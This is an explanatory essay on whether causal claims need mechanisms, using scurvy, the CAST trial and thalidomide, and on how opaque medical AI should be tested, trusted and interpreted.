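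Robert Falcon Scott took Koettlitz to Antarctica in 1901 as his chief doctor. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* (Armston-Sheret, 2024) describes how the organisers excluded salt meat as too dangerous. Medical staff checked the purity of every tin as the cook opened it, but the men still got scurvy. Fresh seal meat cured them, along with some watercress Koettlitz had grown. For the long sledge journey south, Scott had seal meat boiled repeatedly to make it lighter. Boiling would have been harmless if scurvy came from tainted meat, but it destroyed the vitamin C. All three men on the journey developed scurvy, and Ernest Shackleton nearly collapsed on the way back.

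The ptomaine theory was false, but it correctly predicted that fresh meat would prevent scurvy. This gave explorers some reason to trust it, but it misled them about what to do with the meat.

Researchers found the cause of scurvy partly by luck. In 1907, while studying another disease, Axel Holst and Theodor Frölich fed guinea pigs grain, and the animals developed something like scurvy. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but guinea pigs, like people, cannot. Researchers could now test any food by checking whether it protected guinea pigs. In 1932 Albert Szent-Györgyi showed that a substance he had isolated, now called ascorbic acid, cured the animals.

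Fourteen years before that, Chick and colleagues showed that the lime juice was useless, so the navy did not need to know about vitamin C to find this out. It could have given limes to some sailors with scurvy and lemons to others, as Lind might have done. But it believed that the acid was the effective ingredient, so a new test seemed unnecessary.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle. Afterwards the ventricles, the chambers that pump blood out of the heart, often produce extra beats. By the 1980s doctors knew that patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. They also knew that a badly timed beat could cause sudden death by setting off ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver and stop pumping. The drugs encainide and flecainide slow the electrical signal through the heart and suppress extra beats,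 so doctors expected them to prevent sudden deaths. *Preventing Sudden Death And The Use Of Prophylactic Implanted Defibrillators* describes how optimistic clinicians were about this approach.

The extra beats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, but this does not show that the drugs prevent death. The extra beats might only be a sign of a badly damaged heart. The drugs might also have another effect on the heart that is worse than the extra beats.

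The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested the inference directly. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to include 4,400. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Each first tried one or more of the drugs while wearing a portable heart recorder. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients, and only these patients went on to the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to stay on a drug or take a placebo. This design favoured the drugs because it excluded patients whose extra beats they had not suppressed.

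The *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of follow-up. In that time, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The difference is 4.6 percentage points, and the calculation used above for an imaginary trial gives a 95% interval of about 2.3 to 6.9 points. So the drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 22 people who took them. The researchers stopped testing these two drugs in April 1989. They continued with a third, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that too because of excess deaths.

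The final count for encainide and flecainide comes from *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991):

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Patients on the drugs were no more likely than those on placebo to faint, have another non-fatal heart attack, or develop a dangerous but non-fatal heart rhythm, so their doctors had no warning. A doctor with 22 such patients would have seen about one extra death in ten months, among people whose hearts were already damaged. Heart recordings would have shown the drug suppressing extra beats as intended. Only a comparison with similar patients on placebo could reveal the harm.

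In 1991 the researchers still did not know how the drugs had caused the deaths. A more recent review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes them to scarring and to areas of heart muscle that were still short of blood. That review and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* both criticize later guidelines for advising against such drugs in nearly every kind of structural heart disease, including kinds that CAST had not studied. They are right that the trial does not settle whether the drugs are safe for those patients. A thickened heart may not react to flecainide as a scarred one does. That depends on how the drug caused harm, which the trial's death counts do not show.

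### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. It also relieved morning sickness, so many pregnant women took it. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. Exactly what Grünenthal had tested is still disputed. The company maintains that it met the standards of the time, while *Thalidomide-Revisited* states that only tests on rodents had confirmed the drug's safety.

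Rodents were a particularly bad choice for testing thalidomide. *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* (Asatsuma-Okumura, Ito and Handa, 2020) reports that one 50-milligram tablet was enough to harm a human embryo if the mother took it between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation. Rats had no limb defects even at 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, nearly 5,000 times the dose per kilogram that a 60-kilogram woman gets from one tablet. Rabbits and monkeys do develop the defects.

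Reports of nerve damage in adults appeared soon after thalidomide went on sale. Frances Kelsey, a physician at the FDA, refused to approve the drug because of these reports and her concerns about its effects in pregnancy. Reports of babies with severe birth defects were also accumulating, but at first people missed or denied the connection to thalidomide. In 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, independently identified the drug as the cause. One typical defect, in which a hand grows almost directly from the shoulder, is otherwise very rare, so doctors could notice a cluster of cases without a trial. Most countries had withdrawn thalidomide by 1962, after it had injured more than 10,000 children, and new cases then stopped.

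Researchers took almost half a century to find which molecule in the body thalidomide acts on. In *Identification of a primary target of thalidomide teratogenicity*, Ito, Ando and colleagues (2010) showed that the drug binds to a protein called cereblon. They had attached thalidomide to tiny beads and looked for proteins that stuck to it. When they gave zebrafish and chick embryos an altered cereblon that thalidomide cannot bind, the drug no longer caused the usual defects. Cereblon helps cells label proteins for destruction, and thalidomide changes which proteins it labels. Researchers have several candidates for the protein whose loss deforms the limbs, but have not established which one is responsible.

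Cereblon also does not fully explain why the rodent tests were misleading. Mouse cereblon differs from human cereblon at a position that matters for recognising some of these proteins. But when researchers gave mice the human amino acid at that position, thalidomide killed some of the fetuses and still did not deform their limbs.

Doctors began using thalidomide again before they knew its mechanism. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. American doctors can prescribe it only through a programme that checks that patients are not pregnant. In Brazil, where leprosy is more common, patients have shared their tablets with people who did not know the danger. Some women thought the packet's picture warning against use in pregnancy meant that the pills were a contraceptive, and more children were born with the same defects.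 So the drug can be reasonably safe without a complete explanation if the restrictions reach the people who take it.

### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

Philosophers of medicine disagree about how much a mechanism should count as evidence. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a cause in the health sciences normally takes evidence both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism connects them. A correlation may come from bias or a third factor, and a plausible mechanism makes this less likely. A mechanism alone isn't enough, because a drug may also act in another way that cancels the benefit.

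CAST illustrates the second problem. Before the trial, doctors had a mechanism but had not shown that patients on the drugs lived longer, so by Russo and Williamson's standard they had not established a benefit. After the trial, everyone accepted that the drugs caused deaths, although the researchers could not explain how. By 1810 the navy likewise had excellent evidence that lemon juice prevented scurvy but no correct explanation of why. People were also sure that thalidomide causes birth defects before researchers identified cereblon's role in 2010.

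Defenders of the thesis can reply that it requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not a description of that mechanism. A large, well-run study can provide this evidence if it rules out the other explanations for a correlation. This reading makes the thesis much easier to accept but also weakens it, because a good enough trial would then meet both requirements on its own.

Evidence-based medicine, a movement that took its name in the early 1990s, gives mechanisms far less weight. It ranks kinds of evidence by how well they protect against error, with randomised trials and systematic reviews of them near the top. The 2011 ranking from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine put reasoning from mechanisms at the bottom. CAST is probably the best argument for this ranking, because the mechanism was plausible, experts believed it, and the trial showed that acting on it was deadly.

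The ranking of evidence is less helpful with scurvy. Its supporters would correctly say that nobody had tested limes, but a navy cannot run a new trial every time it changes its suppliers, casks or cooking. To decide which changes matter, it needs at least a rough idea of what makes the treatment work. With thalidomide, the decisive evidence came from doctors' observations of unusual cases, which normally rank well below trials. Supporters of evidence-based medicine do allow for this when an effect is this dramatic.

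The philosopher Jeremy Howick, who helped to write the Oxford ranking, accepts reasoning from mechanisms as evidence that a treatment works if it meets two conditions. The chain from the treatment to an outcome that patients care about must have no important gaps, and the reasoning must allow for the complexity of bodies and the role of chance in how they react. The case for encainide and flecainide meets neither condition. Nobody had shown that suppressing extra beats prevents deaths, and the argument left out the drugs' other possible effects on a damaged heart. The acid theory of lemon juice fails too, since Lind's patients had taken acid without recovering.

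Howick's position fits the three cases best, but his conditions are hard to apply in advance. In 1985 many cardiologists would have called the chain of reasoning behind the heart drugs complete, although the gap in it is obvious now. If they had asked what evidence supported each step, they would at least have found that the last step had none of its own.

Howick is also sceptical of using mechanisms to apply results from one group to another. In 2013 he, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson argued that knowledge of mechanisms is usually too incomplete for this, and that they can behave differently outside the laboratory. Thalidomide supports their argument, since researchers who knew its target still could not reproduce the limb defects in mice. Scurvy is a partial exception. Results from guinea pigs applied to sailors because humans and guinea pigs both need vitamin C from food, although Holst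 and Frölich did not know this when they chose the animal.

### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, calls the practice of using answers before anyone can explain them "intellectual debt". As with a loan, the benefits come early, and the explanation is left for later. Researchers may find it quickly, after decades, or never. Zittrain thinks such debts are often worth taking on, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody could explain how it works. But he argues that machine learning is extending the practice from drug discovery to many other fields, because it produces useful answers without a theory behind them.

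Zittrain's most immediate worry is that people cannot predict how an unexplained system will handle unusual cases. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat in a way that people could not see, and Google's image recogniser classified it as guacamole. He also fears that research will shift from explanation towards prediction, and move into companies that are satisfied with answers that work.

His remaining worry is that the debts compound when systems take in one another's output. He illustrates this with a used biology textbook that two sellers on Amazon priced automatically. Each day one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Together the two rules multiplied the price by

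0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268,

an increase of about 27% a day. At that rate a $50 book would pass $1.7 million, which is roughly what the cheaper copy cost when the biologist Michael Eisen heard about it, in about 44 days. Each rule made sense for the seller who used it, and the absurd price came from the combination.

These rules were simple enough for Eisen to work out from a few days of prices, so the example shows that systems can interact badly even when each is easy to understand. If neither rule had been readable, the sellers would have had more trouble finding the fault. That supports Zittrain's concern, but it is a weaker claim than saying that opacity causes the bad interactions.

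Zittrain similarly writes that as more unexplained drugs come into use, the number of tests needed to find harmful interactions grows exponentially. That is true if researchers have to test every possible combination, because 20 drugs can be combined in more than a million ways. But 20 drugs form only 190 pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of drugs. Knowing a mechanism reduces the work further. For example, a doctor who knows how ibuprofen affects the kidneys expects it to raise a patient's lithium level.

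He proposes that society keep a balance sheet of where it relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers can look first for the explanations that matter most. He would worry little about a machine-generated pizza recipe and much more about medical predictions. He also suggests depositing otherwise secret data and algorithms so that outside researchers could study them.

Scurvy supports Zittrain's account best of the three cases. The navy relied for decades on a cure it could not explain, and the harm came when it changed the juice. The heart drugs are a problem for his account. Cardiologists believed they understood encainide and flecainide, so a balance sheet of unexplained treatments would probably have left them out. Zittrain writes that people who have a theory get advance warning when it stops working well, but the cardiologists got none, because the extra beats disappeared as their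 theory predicted while patients died. A useful balance sheet would also have to list untested explanations.

The cases provide less evidence about compounding. The nearest example is an outbreak of scurvy among the infants of wealthy families in the late nineteenth century. Heating cow's milk killed dangerous bacteria but also destroyed its vitamin C, and doctors took several years to identify the disease. Telling parents to stop heating the milk would have exposed the babies to infection again, but doctors eventually found that a little onion juice or cooked potato solved the problem. This example involves one improvement that removed something nobody knew the milk contained, rather than a network of opaque systems acting on one another's answers. For his argument about such networks, Zittrain has to rely on cases like the textbook.

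## Diagnostic AI judged by the standards for medicines

In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that hospitals should judge AI much as they judge medicines. In his view, an opaque system that reads scans or predicts who will fall ill should have to pass good tests for a stated task, but nobody should have to explain how it reaches its answers. One of his medical examples was lithium, which works although nobody can fully explain how. The heart drugs in CAST, by contrast, killed patients even though specialists could explain why they ought to save lives.

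### Why London puts testing before explanation

London begins with structural engineering. An engineer designing a bridge knows which properties of the site and materials matter, and can calculate to within a useful margin of error how the bridge will behave under load. The engineer can give reasons for each choice, and others can check them. It seems natural to expect the same of doctors, and of any machine that does part of a doctor's job.

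London replies that engineers know nearly all the causes that affect a bridge, while doctors know only some of those that affect a patient. He describes many medical decisions as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Doctors prescribe drugs whose effects nobody can explain. They also have to decide whether a trial's result applies to a patient who is older or sicker than the participants, and they may be unable to say how they weighed the differences.

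The theories doctors do have are often wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though researchers had some reason to expect each one to work. Other theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it did not. Another false theory led doctors to give patients with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow. In a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, people at high risk of lung cancer were more likely to get the disease, and to die, if they took the supplements.

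London concludes that the results of careful tests are often sounder than the theories people offer to explain them. If an opaque system detects a disease more accurately than a readable one, a hospital that chooses the readable one will miss some cases. He therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", unless those models benefit patients in some other way that makes up for the errors.

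He also thinks that people who demand interpretability have not settled what they want. They may want a plausible explanation after the fact, but people can produce one for almost any decision, and it may not give the real reason. Or they may want to follow every calculation, which would rule out large neural networks and most human decisions.

He instead proposes rules much like those for drugs. Developers would name the task a system is meant for and test the system on data from several places to find the conditions under which it stops being accurate. They would then compare it with ordinary care in a trial that measures outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals would use the system only for that task and keep checking it.

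London's examples show that an explanation is a poor substitute for a test, but not that it adds nothing to one, and few of his opponents want to skip testing. A doctor who avoids giving ibuprofen to a patient on lithium is relying on both trials and a known mechanism. So the argument works best where people have to give up accuracy to get an explanation. London limits his conclusion to fields that lack causal knowledge, but medicine as a whole has some, though less than bridge-building does.

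### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

London and his critics both discuss a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors could then admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks made the best predictions. On one set of records, a network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a method assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

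Another method was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because doctors usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered their risk.

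The network had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received extra care, the network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a form they could correct by changing one number.

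Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained a better readable model on the records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. For each patient it adds up a score:

score = baseline + a term for each fact about the patient + terms for a few pairs of facts

It then converts the score into a probability of death, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. An asthma term of −0.5 (an invented figure) would lower that risk to about 6%. Doctors who saw the term could set it to zero, or change it to +0.5, which would raise the risk to about 15%.

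This model scored 0.858 and logistic regression 0.843. The 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same records, so making the model readable seems to have reduced its accuracy little, if at all. In the model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered predicted risk, probably because those patients had received earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers had been right to worry about what else the network might have learned. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, they had missed the chest-pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-based method had not found it.

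London draws another lesson. The records showed which patients died with the care hospitals gave them, and a model that rated asthmatics as low-risk was right about those outcomes. But the project needed to know who would die without that care. A readable model cannot supply this information, and doctors who read it may be tempted to treat its associations as causes. London thinks the mistake would have been to use the model for a task nobody had validated it for. Caruana (2022) partly agrees. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, he calls the original model correct for actuarial uses such as health insurance, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

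London is right about where the error came from, but Caruana has the better method for catching it. Suppose 5 in 100 asthmatics die when they go to intensive care and 20 in 100 would die at home. Researchers usually test a model on records they kept out of its training. Those records would also show 5 deaths in 100, so the model would pass. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit could reveal the problem, but only by sending asthmatics home, whereas reading the model's rule revealed it without putting anyone at risk.

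### Accurate predictions from the wrong features

Two later cases show how much a test can miss if its data share a flaw with the training data. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined AI systems that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Developers had often taken images of infected patients from one collection and images of other patients from another. A system could therefore use any difference between the collections to help it get the right answer, including how patients were standing and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray. The systems did well on new images from the same collections but much worse on images from other hospitals.

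The tests London asks for, on data from several places, would have caught this. DeGrave and colleagues also used tools that highlight the parts of an image that most affect a system's answer, which helped show why the systems failed. Ratti and Zuchowski point out that such tools can expose a bad reason for an answer, even though they cannot establish that a system works.

In the second case, Gregory Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2020 that machine learning could use traces of microbial DNA to tell tumours from normal tissue, and 32 types of cancer from one another. The reported accuracy ranged from 95% to 100%. They had searched databases of microbes for the DNA sequences that did not match a standard human genome, about 7% of the total.

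In 2023 Abraham Gihawi and colleagues found two serious errors in this work. First, most of the sequences identified as microbial were human. Tumour DNA has many mutations, so some of it does not match the standard genome, and the microbe databases contained mislabelled human sequences. Second, when the original team adjusted the data to remove differences between laboratories, they accidentally gave each type of cancer its own pattern of numbers, even for microbes that the samples did not contain. The machine-learning programs then recognised these patterns. Poore and several co-authors defended their conclusions in a new analysis, but *Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024.

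More samples processed in the same way would have produced the same excellent scores. Biologists had reason to be suspicious because some of the microbes live in extreme environments and nobody had reported them in people. This knowledge about cancer and microbes was useful even to someone who knew nothing about the inside of the network.

### Whether doctors owe patients an explanation

The philosopher Berman Chan argued in 2023 that reliability is not enough, because doctors owe patients reasons. A patient who hears an upsetting diagnosis may refuse to believe it unless the doctor can explain it. A patient choosing between treatments needs to know why the doctor recommends one, and may be more willing to put up with side effects if they understand the reasons. Chan concluded that a doctor who passes on a recommendation they cannot explain gives worse care, even if the recommendation is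 correct.

He allows two exceptions. A doctor may use AI as a writer uses a spellchecker, accepting a suggestion only after confirming it independently. And a patient in a desperate situation may have so little to lose that a possible benefit outweighs the lack of an explanation.

Chan thinks lithium is a poor comparison. A psychiatrist cannot say how lithium steadies mood but knows why a particular patient should take it. The patient has a condition for which trials have shown a benefit, and resembles the people in those trials in age and other respects. When an opaque AI system makes a recommendation, the doctor does not know which facts about the patient led to it.

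A defender of AI could argue that a doctor can cite trials of the system too, and that being right for 95 of every 100 patients like this one seems much the same kind of reason. But the lithium trials tested the treatment that the patient will receive, while a trial of a system that recommends treatments tests the practice of following its advice. That advice differs from patient to patient, so hardly anyone in the trial may have received this particular recommendation. This is less of a problem for a system that only decides whether a scan shows one disease, because every patient in the trial faced the same question.

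Patients may also care less about explanations than Chan supposes. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) cites a study of citizens' juries in which people were less inclined to put explanation above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. This suggests that patients should have some say in the choice between accuracy and explanation, but it does not refute Chan, because a majority's preference does not remove a doctor's obligation to a patient who asks why.

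### Whether a more accurate system makes patients healthier

Hatherley and colleagues accept London's aim of improving patients' health but object for a different reason. A diagnosis helps only if somebody acts on it properly, and doctors may misread the output of a system they do not understand, or ignore it even after seeing the system perform well. A less accurate system that doctors understand could then do more good, so Hatherley and colleagues argue that a blanket preference for accuracy may itself be a lethal prejudice.

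The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and blood pressure, and the pneumonia records support her. Hospitals may therefore not have to choose between accuracy and readability. Explanations that researchers add to an opaque system afterwards are less satisfactory, because they only approximate what the system does, and a highlighted patch on a scan gives a doctor who disagrees little reason to change her mind.

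*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) collects experiments on how people use AI advice. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time with its help and 55.5% without it, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, which involved 181 professional recruiters assessing job candidates, those with a system that was 85% accurate did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

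Better explanations would not necessarily have helped. Buijsman acknowledges that in most studies, showing people which features influenced an AI system's answer hardly improves their decisions, although explanations designed to make a particular answer easy to check have done better. He would let people use opaque systems in supporting roles, as long as they can explain the final decision without referring to the system.

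Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate system could make patients healthier, but none of this is evidence that one has. The experiments count against judging a system by its accuracy score alone. They don't count against London's full proposal, since he also wants trials that measure outcomes.

### What randomised trials have found

The Swedish MASAI trial, one of the largest tests of AI in medicine, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women having breast screening to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists normally read each scan. In the other group, an AI system scored every scan for risk, one radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. Radiologists in this group could also see what the system had marked as suspicious.

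In results published in 2025, screening found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (6.4 per thousand) and 262 among 52,872 in the control group (5.0 per thousand). Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, and the false alarm rate was nearly the same, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers found between screenings, which include tumours that the radiologists had missed. In 2026 they reported 82 such cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a 12% reduction, but the 95% interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial gives good evidence that the AI method misses few, if any, additional cancers while saving a great deal of work, but it does not establish that fewer women die.

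In a 2025 trial of a language model, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage them. Doctors who could use OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual resources, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.2 points. The model alone did about as well as the doctors who used it. The trial did not directly measure effects on patients' health.

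Members of the public got much less out of such models. In a trial published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did no better than a control group who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be easier to use, but higher scores on medical questions would not show that they are.

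The MASAI trial comes closest to what London asks for. It tested an AI system in the setting where people would use it, as part of a complete method of reading scans. Its results support only that method, in which radiologists still read every scan.

### Reliability without an explanation

Someone who relies on a trial in this way implicitly accepts reliabilism, the view that a belief can be justified because the process behind it is reliable, even if nobody can explain the process. The philosopher Juan Durán has developed a version for computers, called computational reliabilism. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it usually gives true outputs over a suitable range of cases. A good record alone is not enough to establish that an algorithm is reliable.

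Durán looks for three kinds of evidence that an algorithm is reliable. The first is technical performance, such as error rates and results on unfamiliar data. The second is whether its developers drew on sound scientific knowledge of the subject. The third is whether other experts have debated, tested and reproduced the results.

To show why accuracy is insufficient, Durán uses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to identify criminals from about 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on the measure used for the pneumonia models. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to about 48%, so the original labels corresponded to some real difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably believe the network's verdicts, because what counts as a crime depends on law and social circumstances, and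 Wu and Zhang designed the network without using anything that researchers know about why people commit crimes.

This verdict seems right, but it makes computational reliabilism less of an alternative to understanding than it first appears. Durán requires a network's builders to know a good deal about the subject, which in medicine includes the mechanisms of disease, even though nobody has to understand the network itself. He also accepts that a system may be reliable only in some places. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, often disagreed with local doctors when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it.

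Durán leaves open how to rank the kinds of evidence or settle conflicts between them. Two hospitals could therefore agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether to rely on it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes treating it as further evidence in a system's favour if people and AI do better together than either does alone. In Goh's trial, the doctors with GPT-4 did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone, so that evidence would be missing.

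Astronomers face a similar problem when they use machine learning to reconstruct images of black holes, because they cannot observe the black holes up close to check the results. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that astronomers should trust an opaque method only where other methods provide independent checks, and that they then have little need for an explanation of how it works. Medicine sometimes has such checks. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious patch on a scan is cancer, but no comparable test can show in advance whether a pneumonia patient would survive if sent home.

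### Testing a system in its conditions of use

Ratti and Zuchowski give the most careful account of what AI developers could take from medicine. They start from an idea London developed with Jonathan Kimmelman, that a molecule is not a treatment by itself. Researchers have to find out at what dose it helps, for which patients, alongside which other drugs, and for how long. By varying these things, they also learn where the benefit stops. The product of this work is the drug together with information about how to use it.

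The information has two uses. It gives people reason to believe that the drug works under the conditions in which researchers tested it. It also lets a doctor compare a new patient with those conditions. Ratti and Zuchowski propose that developers assemble a similar body of information for each AI system, which they call a learning ensemble. It has three parts:

| Part | What developers would record | A failure it could expose |
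|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Sources and quality of the data, equipment, intended users | X-ray systems that recognised the image collection |
| Performance | Error rates, overall and for different groups of patients | X-ray systems that missed more disease in underserved groups |
| Function | The decision that the output should support | A pneumonia model that predicted deaths under existing care |

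The last part matters because a system can do what its developers trained it to do and still be the wrong tool. The pneumonia model sorted patients by risk of death, but the hospital wanted to decide who needed a bed. Ratti and Zuchowski agree with London here. They think a written statement of what the records measured would have revealed the mismatch, even if the model itself was unreadable.

That is plausible for asthma, though it is easier to say in hindsight. It is less clear that anyone would have listed chest pain, which the researchers overlooked for about twenty years. A record of this kind works well for preventing mistakes that people already know to look for.

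A hospital also has to decide whether it is similar enough to the places where developers tested a system. Doctors can often judge this for a drug because they know how the body handles it, and they know, for example, that weak kidneys matter for a patient on lithium. For a neural network, a new brand of scanner might matter a great deal or not at all, and without some knowledge of what the network relies on, the hospital can find out only by testing it on site.

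### When the system changes after the test

A lithium ion today is the same as one in 1949, so old trials are still relevant to today's patients. AI models, however, are often updated by their developers. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses what happens when a new version gives a different answer for the same patient and expert users cannot say why. The paper calls this update opacity. Two hospitals with the same product may also get different answers if each has updated it on its own schedule or with its own data.

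An update that makes a diagnostic model more accurate can still lead doctors to make worse decisions for a while. Suppose the old version made 100 errors in 1,000 cases and the new one makes 80. The update may have corrected 70 of the old errors and introduced 50 new ones. Doctors who had learned when to distrust the old version will not expect the new errors.

Developers could avoid this by never updating a model, which would keep it as constant as a molecule. But a fixed model can become less accurate as diseases, equipment and treatments change. The pneumonia model's predictions for asthmatics depended on hospitals continuing to send them to intensive care. If hospitals had acted on those predictions and stopped doing so, the predictions would have become false. Lithium's effect on a patient does not depend in this way on what doctors believe about it.

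Telling doctors about every change would not work either, because they would not have time to read the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that developers monitor each system and tell users when a change is large enough to affect how far they should rely on it. This would help, but someone has to set the threshold, and a change that is small on average can be large for a small group of patients. A hospital relying on a trial of the old version would still have to decide how much new testing the update needs.

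### Utah's staged pilot of AI prescribing

Regulators have begun to let AI systems make some treatment decisions under supervision that they relax in stages. In a Utah pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported that month, in "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions", that the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

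The stages resemble the phases of drug testing, and the narrow task and mild treatments keep the likely harm from a mistake small. But a physician who approves a prescription is judging whether it looks reasonable, without finding out whether the patient's skin improves. A randomised comparison could show whether patients' skin improves as much as it would have after an ordinary visit.

The numbers are also too small to rule out uncommon errors. If the system made a serious mistake for one patient in 100, the chance of seeing no such mistake in the first 100 patients would be 37% (0.99^100). If the mistake affected one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in the first 500 would be about 61%.

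## A fully mapped microprocessor and a fully mapped worm

Trials can miss rare errors, so it would help to know both how often an AI system is right and how it works. Researchers can read every weight in a neural network, and neuroscientists have long wanted that kind of access to a brain. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested how much such access would help by applying the standard methods of brain research to an old computer chip that engineers already understood completely.

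### The radio and the chip

The idea came from the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik's essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), which imagines biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio with the methods of their field. They buy a large supply of identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher finds that removing a certain wire stops the music, and gives the name "Most Important Component" to the metal rod at the end of that wire. Another shows that some radios play without the rod but need a piece of graphite instead. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that selects between the two parts.

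Eventually the biologists have a catalogue of every part and connection. They can replace a part that is visibly burnt, but if several parts are out of tune they will probably fail, because they can't see the fault in the parts' appearance or connections. A trained repairman could fix the radio, and Lazebnik attributed the difference to language. An engineer can calculate from a circuit diagram because it follows fixed rules and gives quantities. A typical biologist's diagram joins proteins with arrows and is little use for prediction.

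*Can a biologist fix a smartphone?* (Kamoun, 2017) replied to Lazebnik that biologists can usefully alter an organism by editing its DNA without understanding the organism deeply. That is true, but Lazebnik had not denied that people can control a system they cannot explain.

Jonas and Kording turned the thought experiment into a real one. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Atari's game console used a nearly identical version. Another team had dissolved the casing of some 6502s in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how the chip's 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) connect. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the original games, and Jonas and Kording recorded ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's "behaviours".

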